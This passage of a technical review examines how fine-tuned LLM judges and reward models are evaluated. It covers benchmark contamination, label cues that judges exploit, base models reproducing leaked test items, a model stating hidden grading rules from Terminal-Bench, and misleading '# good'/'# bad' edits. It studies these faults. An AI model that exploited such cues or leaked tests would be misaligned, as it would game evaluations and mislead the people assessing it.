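That additional loss comes from few items. After the edit, the experimental model got 21 fewer right and the standard version got 7 fewer. If neither model improved on any item, the difference between those losses has a *z* of about 2.8. If each model also corrected seven earlier errors and made seven more new ones, the totals would be the same but *z* would fall to 1.9. Both calculations treat the two models' changes as independent. Because Wang reports only the totals, the evidence could be anywhere from borderline to fairly strong.

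Training on JudgeBench items, which would be contamination, is also only one possible explanation for the result. The experimental model may instead have trained on other data with the same instruction, or on data that taught it to rely heavily on a clearly marked final answer.

Wang had an interest in the comparison as lead author of both HelpSteer2, which Liu and colleagues list as an NVIDIA preference dataset, and a reward model that scored lower than Skywork's. But the reward models and JudgeBench are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

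The third version of Liu and colleagues' paper describes a wider search for contamination, covering shared sequences of 5 to 13 words in the answers as well as the prompts. The team had a large Qwen model check the matches and found no true copies among the new ones. This makes verbatim contamination less likely but doesn't rule out paraphrased items or reliance on the five-letter format. The account of this search doesn't discuss Wang's test, but the paper now includes RLHF experiments, whose absence Wang had criticised.

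### A cue that held-out data did not expose

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) shows how badly a label cue can mislead, even when no test items have leaked. Xu and Gao studied judges that read a log of an AI agent's actions and name the step that caused the agent to fail. In one log, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found the book. A judge should have to compare this step with earlier ones to spot the error.

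Xu and Gao used 311 logs of an agent playing a text-based game, each with 30 steps. The benchmark's builders had created the failures by inserting an instruction at one step to make the agent err, then letting it continue. In 310 of the logs, the faulty step was the last one that included the agent's written reasoning, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

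Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small Qwen models on these labels, training each twice with different seeds. All four judges scored between 99.7% and 100% on tasks they had not trained on, while GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 58.8%. By the usual standards, the fine-tuned judges had generalised almost perfectly.

The researchers then filled the empty reasoning fields that came after the error with relevant text written by another model. The error stayed where it was, so the right answer did not change.

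| Judge | Original accuracy | Points lost after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, two runs | 99.7–100% | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, two runs | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

Several controls link these losses to the missing cue. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points, so the added text did not make the logs much harder to read. A simple word-based classifier that judges each step separately, and so can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9.0 points. In separate tests on one run of each fine-tuned model, Xu and Gao added a generic sentence to every step before the error, which left the cue in place, and reworded the faulty step. Neither change lowered the judges' scores.

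At most 8.4% of the judges' correct answers moved to step 30, where the reasoning now ended, so the judges did not simply follow the cue to its new position. Most wrong answers fell on other late steps. An audit that only checked whether the answers had moved with the cue would have missed how much the judges depended on it.

The larger judge still scored about 64% and 69% after the edit, above GPT-4.1's 55%. It may have learned something about finding errors, but it could also have used a second cue, the wording of the faulty step. The word-based classifier identified every faulty step in the original logs from that wording alone. Its most informative words included "already", "so" and "now". Xu and Gao could not tell whether the wording made the mistakes obvious to a careful reader or carried traces of the inserted instruction.

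These results come from one agent, two model sizes and a task other than choosing between two answers. But pairwise benchmarks can have the same weakness, as with the human-written solutions in RewardBench's mathematics section and the plainer correct answers in *JudgeProfile*'s RM-Bench subset. If training pairs come from the same procedure, splitting them into training and test sets leaves the cue in both.

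Planted errors are a particular risk. On AFTraj, another benchmark in Xu and Gao's audit, a classifier trained on failure logs found 77.8% of planted errors but only 30.9% of the errors agents made on their own. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with no such training, found 63.9% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The trained classifier led overall only because about two-thirds of the test errors were planted. The planted and natural errors came largely from different subject areas, which may explain part of the difference.

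### Looking for cues in a pairwise test

Two of Xu and Gao's methods also apply to pairs of answers. A researcher can hide part of the item, such as the prompt, and train a simple classifier to guess the label from the rest. If the classifier succeeds, a judge can score high on the benchmark without comparing the answers with the prompt. The researcher can then check the judge's accuracy on the items the classifier gets wrong.

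Suppose the longer answer is the correct choice in 80 of 100 pairs. A base model gets 68 of those 80 right and 17 of the other 20, for 85% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it gets all 80 right but only 10 of the other 20, for 90%. Overall accuracy has risen by five points, but accuracy on the 20 pairs where the shorter answer is correct has fallen from 85% to 50%.

### Leaked answers in base models

Contamination can also happen before fine-tuning. Judge benchmarks often reuse questions from older tests, so a base model may already have been trained on the answers. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported a search for such leaks in four public base models, using 20 benchmarks.

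The method relies on the fact that base models tend to keep writing after they answer. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it continue past its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options and the reference answer, all identical to the original except for capitalization and spacing. None of this text was in the model's input. One model reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a programming problem.

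Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 34.6% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1%, and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. None of the four reproduced more than 0.4% of MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge questions, though a model may have been trained on items that it does not reproduce.

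The study did not test judges, but its findings are relevant to them because RewardBench and RM-Bench use HumanEval problems and PPE uses GPQA. A judge that has memorized the reference solution to a programming problem can compare both answers with it, which is easier than finding the bug without it.

Such a leak may not affect the measured gain from fine-tuning, because it can raise the base model's score as much as the fine-tuned model's. But fine-tuning could teach a model to use memorized solutions that it did not use before. Measuring the gain separately on leaked and unleaked questions would help distinguish these two cases. Leaks distort comparisons between judges built on different base models.

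*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports an adjusted score that counts every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. For example, it cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, which is a poor estimate of the model's programming ability.

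### Comparing the remedies

A private test set is the most direct protection against copying, and Wang recommends keeping the data closed for some reward-model benchmarks. But outsiders can't recheck the labels, and sending the items to a model on another company's servers discloses them to that company. Developers who can submit repeatedly can still use their scores to choose training data.

Hiding a benchmark's tests from the model during an evaluation is not enough if the model could have seen them in training. The programming benchmark Terminal-Bench hides its tests during evaluation, but its dataset is available online. An automatic check in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden grading rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions for writing a piece of choral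 music, K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the task had not mentioned them.

A public benchmark can start out absent from models' training data if its prompts are new. RewardBench 2 appeared in June 2025, after Liu and colleagues had done much of the development work on their V2 models. Their experimental model scored 86.5% on it, compared with 82.1% for the best earlier model. This is good evidence that its lead did not come entirely from leaked tests or from data chosen for older benchmarks. New prompts lose this advantage as developers start using them to train and select models, and they don't prevent a model from using a cue that the new items share with existing training data.

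Open training data lets outsiders search for both copies and cues. Lambert found Skywork's overlap in 2024 because the company had published its dataset, while Wang had no data to search in 2025. Wang argues that RewardBench's leaderboard gives developers a reason to keep their data secret, because it flags models known to have trained on contaminated data but can't flag models whose data outsiders haven't seen. Wang proposes labeling every model on a leaderboard by how much its developer has released.

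Testing a model on edited copies of test items requires no access to its training data, so the method suits closed models. But editing an item can also make it harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two models lost 13.3 and 15.8 points when researchers altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Some of that loss may be due to harder tasks rather than familiarity with the originals. To account for this, Wang and Xu and Gao tested other models on the same edited items for comparison.

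The result also depends on the edit. When Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields with one generic sentence instead of relevant text, the losses of the fine-tuned and untrained judges overlapped. A researcher who tried only that edit could have missed the judges' reliance on the cue.

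## What did the fine-tuning itself contribute?

Even on a test without leaks or label cues, a fine-tuned judge can owe its lead to something other than its training. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 0.902 on PointRubric. The untuned 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 0.888 when it wrote out its answers. When they instead compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", it scored 0.907, slightly higher than the fine-tuned model.

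Claims that a fine-tuned judge beats another model usually rest on comparisons between systems that differ in several ways. The systems may have different base models, training data, prompts and output formats, and one may use far more computation per verdict. Any of these differences could explain the result.

### Comparisons that isolate the training

The most useful baseline is the base model with its own best prompt, since better prompting alone can raise accuracy a great deal, as Yue and colleagues' instructions did for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Tan and colleagues tested different models with the same prompt, which shows how the models compare under that prompt but not how well each could do with its own best prompt.

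Scalar reward models need another baseline. The small layer that produces the score starts with arbitrary weights, so accuracy before training is close to chance. A rise from 25% to 70% on RewardBench 2 would therefore show that training worked, but not that the new data or method was good. To test the data or method, researchers can train the same base model on other data or with another method and compare the results. They can also prompt the base model to judge in words, to measure how well it could judge before they added the layer.

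Training on the same labels with another method shows whether the method matters. Cao and colleagues compared reweighting with fine-tuning in this way, and fine-tuning did worse when labels were scarce. Training with the same method on unrelated data shows how much of the gain depends on the subject of the examples. In Su and colleagues' experiment, a judge gained 9.8 points in mathematics from training on mathematics and 6.0 from training only on safety pairs, so only the other 3.8 points depended on the mathematics examples.

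A model can often judge better if it writes more before giving its verdict. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, gained about ten points on JudgeBench between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. If a fine-tuned judge reasons at length and its base model answers in one word, a gain of that size could come from the reasoning alone.

Model size predicts a judge's running time poorly. Xie and colleagues timed two judges on the same 385 criteria. An 8B model took 492 seconds to generate its verdicts, while a classifier applied to the internal state of a 1.7B model took 31 seconds. The 8B judge took 15.8 times as long, although the model has only 4.7 times as many parameters. The judging format also affects running time, because scoring four answers separately takes four judgments, while comparing every pair takes six.

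### Fine-tuning small judges on criteria

Xie and colleagues' static tests come close to the comparison with the same base model. In these tests, the judge reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer meets one criterion. Each PointRubric question has two mandatory criteria, which count three times as much as each of the other four. Using the same weights, one member of the research team agreed with 90.9% of a sample of GPT-4o's labels.

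The researchers tested Qwen3 models of four sizes before and after fine-tuning, and read each model's verdicts in three ways. They had the model write its verdict, compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No", and trained a linear classifier on its hidden state, the list of numbers inside the model after it has read the input. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and applies a cutoff. Training it doesn't change the language model.

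| Model size | Written verdict: untuned | Written verdict: fine-tuned | Yes/No probabilities: untuned | Yes/No probabilities: fine-tuned | Classifier: untuned | Classifier: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.560 | 0.582 | 0.604 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.902 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.875 | 0.845 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.846 | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.912 |

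The 1.7B model's written verdicts improved by 38.4 points, but from a very low start of 0.518. A judge that always said yes would score about 0.64, because answers across the benchmark averaged about 6.4 points out of 10 under GPT-4o's labels. The untuned model must have rejected many criteria that GPT-4o marked as met, or failed to give readable verdicts. Xie and colleagues don't report the share of readable verdicts on PointRubric, so it is hard to tell which problem was worse.

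Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", with a slightly different prompt, raised the untuned model's score to 0.766. That recovers 24.8 of the 38.4 points without any training. The classifier reached 0.875, 2.7 points below the fine-tuned model's written verdicts. The 95% intervals for these two scores don't overlap, so fine-tuning probably achieved something that a linear classifier could not.

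However, the other two methods' scores fell after the 1.7B model was fine-tuned, from 0.875 to 0.845 for the classifier and from 0.766 to 0.713 for the probability method. If fine-tuning had improved the model's general understanding of the criteria, all three scores should have risen.

At 8B, fine-tuning lowered the score for written verdicts from 0.888 to 0.846, a drop too large to attribute to the choice of test questions. The classifier's score hardly changed, going from 0.914 to 0.912, so the model still held the information it needed. One possible cause of the drop is that Xie and colleagues trained the models to output the verdicts for a whole rubric at once but tested them on one criterion at a time. This mismatch may have mattered little for the 1.7B model because it had much more to gain from learning to give clear verdicts, which the 8B model could already do.

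### New judging ability or a new way of answering?

Learning the output format can't explain all of the improvement. On the science test, RaR-Science-Static, with met and unmet criteria weighted equally, fine-tuning raised the score of the 1.7B model's written verdicts from 0.443 to 0.708. The classifier on the untuned model scored 0.835.

Here the untuned model's main fault was leniency. It was wrong on 40.9% of the 4,518 decisions, mostly because it accepted criteria that GPT-4o had rejected (33.7% of all decisions). It wrongly rejected criteria in another 4.2% of decisions. The remaining errors, 3% of decisions, were probably unreadable outputs.

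One question was about the main process that releases energy in stars. The answer was only that hydrogen turns into helium by nuclear fusion. A criterion also required an explanation that fusion converts mass into energy, but the untuned model still marked it as met. To correct this, a judge has to learn how strictly GPT-4o applies a criterion. That involves more than formatting, but it doesn't require a better grasp of physics.

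A stricter cutoff might have removed much of the leniency without fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues chose the classifier's cutoff on development questions, but for the probability method they used whichever of "Yes" and "No" was more likely. The probability method scored 0.449 on the science test, almost the same as the written verdicts. Trying other cutoffs for it on the development questions would have made it a stronger baseline.

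The classifier learned from GPT-4o's labels on the same training questions as the fine-tuned model, so it too could learn GPT-4o's standards. Its success shows that the untuned model's hidden state contained useful information, but not that the model could have used that information to judge well without training.

Some of that information may be simple. On the science test, a classifier that read the model's state after only the first of its 28 layers scored 0.738, higher than the fine-tuned model's written verdicts scored. A classifier that read the 16th layer, the one Xie and colleagues chose, scored only about ten points higher than the first-layer classifier. The first-layer score may partly reflect wording or style. Each question had only two answers, the dataset's reference answer and one written by Qwen3-4B, so a classifier could raise its score by telling the two sources apart.

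The results therefore suggest that most of the 1.7B model's gain on PointRubric came from turning information it already had into verdicts that matched GPT-4o's. They don't show how much of this was due to formatting rather than learning GPT-4o's standards. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning the original model on its own verdicts, taken from the probabilities it gives "Yes" and "No" and written in the required format. Any improvement in the written verdicts could not then come from GPT-4o's labels.

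Studies of models' internal workings also suggest that fine-tuning adapts existing abilities. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) compared Themis, a judge that rates text from 1 to 5, with the untuned Llama-3-8B model it was built from. They took news summaries and planted one error in each. While a model processed a faulty summary, they replaced some of its internal values with those it had produced for the clean version, then measured how far the rating moved back toward the clean summary's rating.

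The untuned model and Themis worked in much the same way. Information about the error reached the end of the input around layer 13 of 32, and later layers turned it into a rating. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of the clean rating, the later layers had an average effect of 0.131 in the untuned model and 0.125 in Themis. Fine-tuning reduced the direct effect of the earlier layers from 0.056 to 0.010 and made the rating emerge at layer 26 instead of layer 28.

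Fine-tuning still changed the judge's behaviour, since the untuned model changed its rating in only about 39% of the pairs and Themis did so far more often. Vasava and Jiang analysed only pairs in which the rating changed, so their findings don't explain why the untuned model missed the other errors. The study also compares only one matched pair of models, on summaries alone.

The output format can affect a judge's verdict on the same content. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In the five general models they studied, the researchers found some components that contributed to both kinds of verdict and others that contributed to only one.

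Feldhus and colleagues then copied the shared components' activity from a prompt that deserved the top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that deserved a "No". Qwen2.5-7B switched to the positive answer in every RewardBench pair, as expected if the two formats share a judgment. Qwen2.5-14B switched in only 41.2%, and the other three models in fewer than a quarter, though with few pairs each. They attribute the lower rates to the last stage of processing, which turns the judgment into an answer, but acknowledge that the judgment itself may depend on the format in these cases. They did not study fine-tuned judges, so their work shows only that fine-tuning could improve this last stage without improving the judgment.

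### Base model, data and number of passes

Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models under controlled conditions to see how training choices affect scores on RewardBench 2. They used two sets of preference pairs, separately and together. The Tülu 3 set has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork's 2024 set has about 80,000. Each figure below is the average score of the best run for that combination.

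| Base model | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5% | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.0% | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5% | 65.2% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7% | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4% | 70.5% | 72.8% |

The choice of base model mattered about as much as the choice of data. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher with its worse dataset than any Tülu model did with both datasets. All four models were trained from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in later training. The search for training settings is unlikely to explain Llama's lead, because Malik and colleagues tried the most settings on the first Tülu model, which gave it more chances of a good result.

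Suppose a team moves from the first Tülu model with Tülu data to Llama with both datasets, and its score rises by 9.3 points, from 63.5% to 72.8%. The new data accounts for 4.7 points of that rise if the team changes the data first, and 3.4 if it changes the base model first. The new base model accounts for the other 4.6 or 5.9 points. If the team skipped the intermediate runs and credited the whole rise to its new data, it would be claiming two or three times the data's effect.

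Much of a reward model's ability can come from general training that other developers did earlier. With both datasets, a reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9%, compared with 72.8% for one built on the Instruct version. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores were 68.2% and 73.3%.

The effects also vary by domain. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base, training on the Tülu data gave a higher score than training on the Skywork data on Factuality (75.4% vs. 62.5%) but a lower one on Focus (76.2% vs. 92.3%). The other base models showed the same pattern, so changing the dataset can sharply raise or lower the score in these two domains.

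Math scores depended more on the base model. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on Math, whether trained on Skywork's data alone or on both datasets, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 69.9%. Malik and colleagues conclude that the base model overwhelmingly determines the result in some domains, such as mathematics. They found no clear trend in the effect of the training data. The first Tülu model scored 62.3% on Math with the Tülu data alone, but 57.9% with both datasets.

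With only the Tülu data, Qwen led Llama on Math by 0.6 points. The gap is this small partly because the comparison uses the run with the best overall average. Qwen scored 70.5% on Math after one pass through the data and 64.5% after two, but the two-pass run was chosen because its overall average was 0.3 points higher.

The combined data contains about 350,000 pairs, more than either set alone, so its higher scores could come from more examples as well as greater variety. Quantity can't be the only reason, because all five base models scored higher with the smaller Skywork set than with the Tülu set. Qwen's average was 9.6 points higher with the combined data than with the Tülu data, and 4.2 of those points came from Ties, a domain with only 102 prompts. Its Ties score rose from 62.4% to 87.6%.

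The number of passes through the training data had smaller effects, which depended on the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model's parameters). The base model and data are the same in the first three rows.

| Base model and data | Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu data | 0.000001 | 57.2% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu data | 0.000003 | 60.0% | 63.5% | 61.9% |
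| Tülu 3 8B, Tülu data | 0.00002 | 55.6% | 52.9% | 49.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tülu data | 0.000003 | 63.4% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

A second training pass raised accuracy by up to 3.5 points at the two lower learning rates but lowered it by 2.7 points at the highest. A third pass never improved on the second. Most developers had trained reward models for one pass to avoid overfitting, so a new method that uses two passes could beat an older baseline by a few points because of the extra pass alone. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since matching runs in the same paper differed by about a point.

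### Judges trained to reason

In 2025 several groups used reinforcement learning to train judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict. The training rewards verdicts that match a known label, so the model can learn whatever reasoning leads to the right answer. These judges are hard to compare with others because the training usually changes the prompt, output length and model parameters at the same time.

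In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned prompts with and without checkable answers into judging tasks with a known correct verdict. *RM-R1* (2025) trains a general instruction-following model in two stages, first on high-quality examples of reasoning, which the paper calls distillation, and then with reinforcement learning on preference data. *JudgeLRM* (2025) presents reinforcement learning as a remedy for the limits of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example outputs. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces TIR-Judge, which can use tools while it reasons.

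The table also includes RM-OPD, a 2026 judge from Su and colleagues, because its result has a clear baseline. The last column gives a comparison to look for before crediting the gain to the training.

| Judge | Stated result | Baseline for that result | Controls or variations tested | Comparison to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Beats o1-mini, and R1 on some benchmarks | Two general reasoning models | Judging format, training method, rewards, starting prompts, length of reasoning | The same base model with a tuned prompt |
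| RM-R1 | Up to 4.9% better on average | Larger models | Several training recipes | The same model before training and after distillation alone |
| JudgeLRM | Reinforcement learning addresses weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | Training method | Both methods with the same data and length of reasoning |
| TIR-Judge | Similar accuracy with or without distillation | The same design with the other training recipe | Distillation, model size, judging format | The untrained model with the same tools |
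| RM-OPD | 86.6% to 96.4% on mathematics pairs | The same base model | Training on safety pairs instead | The same base model with a tuned prompt |

J1 outperformed o1-mini and R1, which shows that a smaller specialised judge could compete with strong general models of that period. This helps anyone choosing a judge, but those models differ from J1 in much more than the training the paper describes, so the comparison doesn't isolate what that training contributed. The tests of different rewards and prompts are better evidence of which parts of the method matter.

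Whitehouse and colleagues found that their J1 judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the answers they were judging. A user can ask an untuned model to do all of this, and GPT-4o had already done better on JudgeBench when it wrote its own answer first. The base model, prompted to follow all three steps, would therefore be a fair baseline for J1. If its accuracy came close to J1's, the training would mainly have saved users from writing the prompt.

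Comparing RM-R1 with larger models measures its efficiency. The comparison shows what a user can get from a model of a given size, but not which training stage produced the advantage. Suppose the starting model scores 74% with a good prompt, 80% after distillation and 82% after reinforcement learning (these numbers are invented). The finished judge would score five points higher than a larger model at 77%, but reinforcement learning would have added only two points.

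JudgeLRM's baseline is closer to what is needed because it compares reinforcement learning with supervised training. Its training prompt includes instructions to reason step by step, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and avoid bias from order, length or style. The supervised judge should receive the same instructions and be free to reason for as long. Otherwise, any gain could come from the prompt or the extra reasoning instead of reinforcement learning.

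TIR-Judge reports a more direct test of distillation. All versions below used 26,000 training examples, and each score is an average over four test categories.

| Model size and test group | One answer at a time, no distillation | One answer at a time, with distillation | Pairs of answers, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, first group | 77.3% | 76.6% | 87.7% |
| 4B, second group | 72.8% | 71.9% | 78.0% |
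| 8B, first group | 81.4% | 81.0% | 87.9% |
| 8B, second group | 76.3% | 76.7% | 82.2% |

Distillation changed the scores by less than a point in either direction, which could be due to chance. Judging pairs instead of single answers raised scores by 5.5 to 11.1 points. If a paper compared a judge that sees both answers with a baseline that scores each answer alone, the difference in format could produce most of the reported gain. Comparing the versions with and without distillation doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because both had it.

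A fair test of any of these judges would give the untuned model the same tools and computation. If the trained judge writes 1,000 words of reasoning per verdict and the untuned model writes 200, researchers could let the untuned model judge each pair five times and take the majority verdict. They could also let it reason for longer in a single attempt, and choose between the two methods by testing them on separate items.

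## Does the improvement hold on new questions, newer answers and altered inputs?

A gain that comes from fine-tuning may still be limited to inputs like those in the training data. Suppose a judge is trained on answers to problems like "What is 17 × 24?" It may later be given a new question, such as one about fractions, or answers from an older model or a newer one, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The judging task or prompt format may also change, for example from choosing between two answers to marking one out of 10. Or the input may contain an edit that should not change the verdict, such as "408" in bold. A judge can handle one of these changes well and another badly, so researchers need to test them separately.

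### The classifier finding of 2024

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran four fine-tuned judges on one another's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM choose between two answers, Prometheus scores a single answer, and Auto-J does both. The table's last column gives the correlation between each judge's scores and the reference scores.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test (pairs) | PandaLM's test (pairs) | Auto-J's test (pairs) | Prometheus's test (scores) |
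|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B, choosing directly | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Scores fell most when the task changed. Prometheus scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test when it had to choose an answer, but 54.2% when it rated each answer separately and the higher rating decided the winner. Scores fell less on new data in a familiar format. JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's test, and Auto-J beat PandaLM there by three points. PandaLM did worse in the other direction, scoring 16 points below JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test.

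The judges also did poorly on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the wrong answer looks better on the surface. They scored 17% to 47%, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%.

Huang and colleagues argued that fine-tuning had turned these models into classifiers tied to one task. To test this, they trained three new judges on JudgeLM's data. On JudgeLM's test, a Vicuna model that wrote its verdict scored 82.4%, a Vicuna model with a classification layer scored 82.2%, and DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that classifies text instead of writing it, scored 81.3%. A model could therefore score well on this test with very little of what a large language model can do.

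The experiment doesn't show how much ability the fine-tuning removed, because Huang and colleagues did not run the base models on the same tests. The untuned Vicuna might have done just as badly on LLMBar. Their prompt experiments give more direct evidence. When they asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both kept to their usual output format. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. But Auto-J could still use a new instruction, since a prompt adapted to safety raised its accuracy on one safety test from 71.8% to 86.9%.

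These judges date from 2023 and early 2024, their base models were weak by current standards, and most were trained on a single format. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a judge trained in 2026 would perform, but the method of swapping tests between judges is still useful.

### The shelf life of a fine-tuned judge

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, separated the effects of new questions and newer answers. They collected answers to DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, from two groups of models. The older models, such as Gemma 2 9B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair had a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The older and newer sets used the same questions, so harder questions could not explain a difference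 in judge accuracy between them.

The researchers trained one judge on the older answers and another on the newer ones. They tested both judges on older and newer answers that had not appeared in training, some to questions from training and some to new questions.

They repeated this with three base models and three training methods. The methods were supervised fine-tuning on correct example judgments from GPT-4o, DPO on both correct and incorrect ones, and a combination of the two. A verdict had to be right with the two answers shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%.

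The table gives changes in percentage points, calculated from the study's raw scores. The first three columns of figures use new questions. The last column compares new with familiar questions for judges trained and tested on newer answers.

| Base model and training | Trained on older answers: newer test answers instead of older | Retrained on newer answers: change on newer answers | Retrained on newer answers: change on older answers | New questions instead of familiar ones |
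|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | −3.0 | – | – | −0.7 |
| Supervised | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral 8B, untrained | −4.7 | – | – | +0.4 |
| Supervised | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | +0.6 |
| DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −5.5 |
| Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −6.4 |
| Mistral 24B, untrained | −2.7 | – | – | +0.3 |
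| Supervised | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −9.4 |
| Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −10.2 |

The improvement over the base model carried over almost completely to newer answers. Averaged over the nine judges, training on older answers added 19.4 points on older answers and 19.3 on newer ones. Every trained judge still scored lower on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges struggle to evaluate newer models. However, the untrained models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the newer answers were harder to judge.

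Training on newer answers produced a larger gain, averaging 23.3 points when the test answers were also newer. Judges trained on older answers therefore missed about four points of possible improvement but kept the gains they had already made. Newer data helped only slightly with supervised fine-tuning (0.3 to 2.0 points) and more with the two methods that used DPO (4.0 to 7.6 points).

The retrained judges remained usable on older answers, where their scores changed by anything from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Mistral 24B lost 2.3 points with DPO, although Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that DPO consistently improved performance here. Each test had 2,500 pairs, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of one point, and the smallest changes in the table may be due to chance.

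After training, accuracy was lower on new questions than on familiar ones in 17 of 18 comparisons. The two sets were about equally hard, since the untrained models' accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between them. Mistral 24B, trained with both methods on newer answers, scored 81.3% on familiar questions and 71.1% on new ones. It had scored about 38% on both before training, so it gained 44 points on familiar questions, and the gain was roughly a quarter smaller on new ones.

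Part of this loss probably occurred because the models had memorised answers to the training questions. The largest model lost the most, which is consistent with memorisation, but Singh and colleagues did not test for it. Their new questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the loss could be larger on a different branch of mathematics or another subject.

The effects were smaller when the study was repeated on MMLU-Pro with two of the base models. The judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer answers and 1.1 to 4.5 on new questions. Retraining on newer answers added 1.3 to 4.4 points on those answers.

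Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers takes less compute than training afresh. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO on the mathematics problems. By their raw scores, it raised accuracy on newer answers by 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral 24B and 0 for Ministral, while training afresh raised it by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3. Training afresh therefore kept an advantage of about four points for the two Mistral models, although Singh and colleagues write that this advantage largely disappeared.

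### Edits that should not change the verdict

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to items from RewardBench. Some imitate noise, such as typos or paraphrasing. Others are meant to mislead, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one. Both answers in a pair usually get the same edit, so a reward model should still prefer the chosen answer even if the edit makes both slightly worse.

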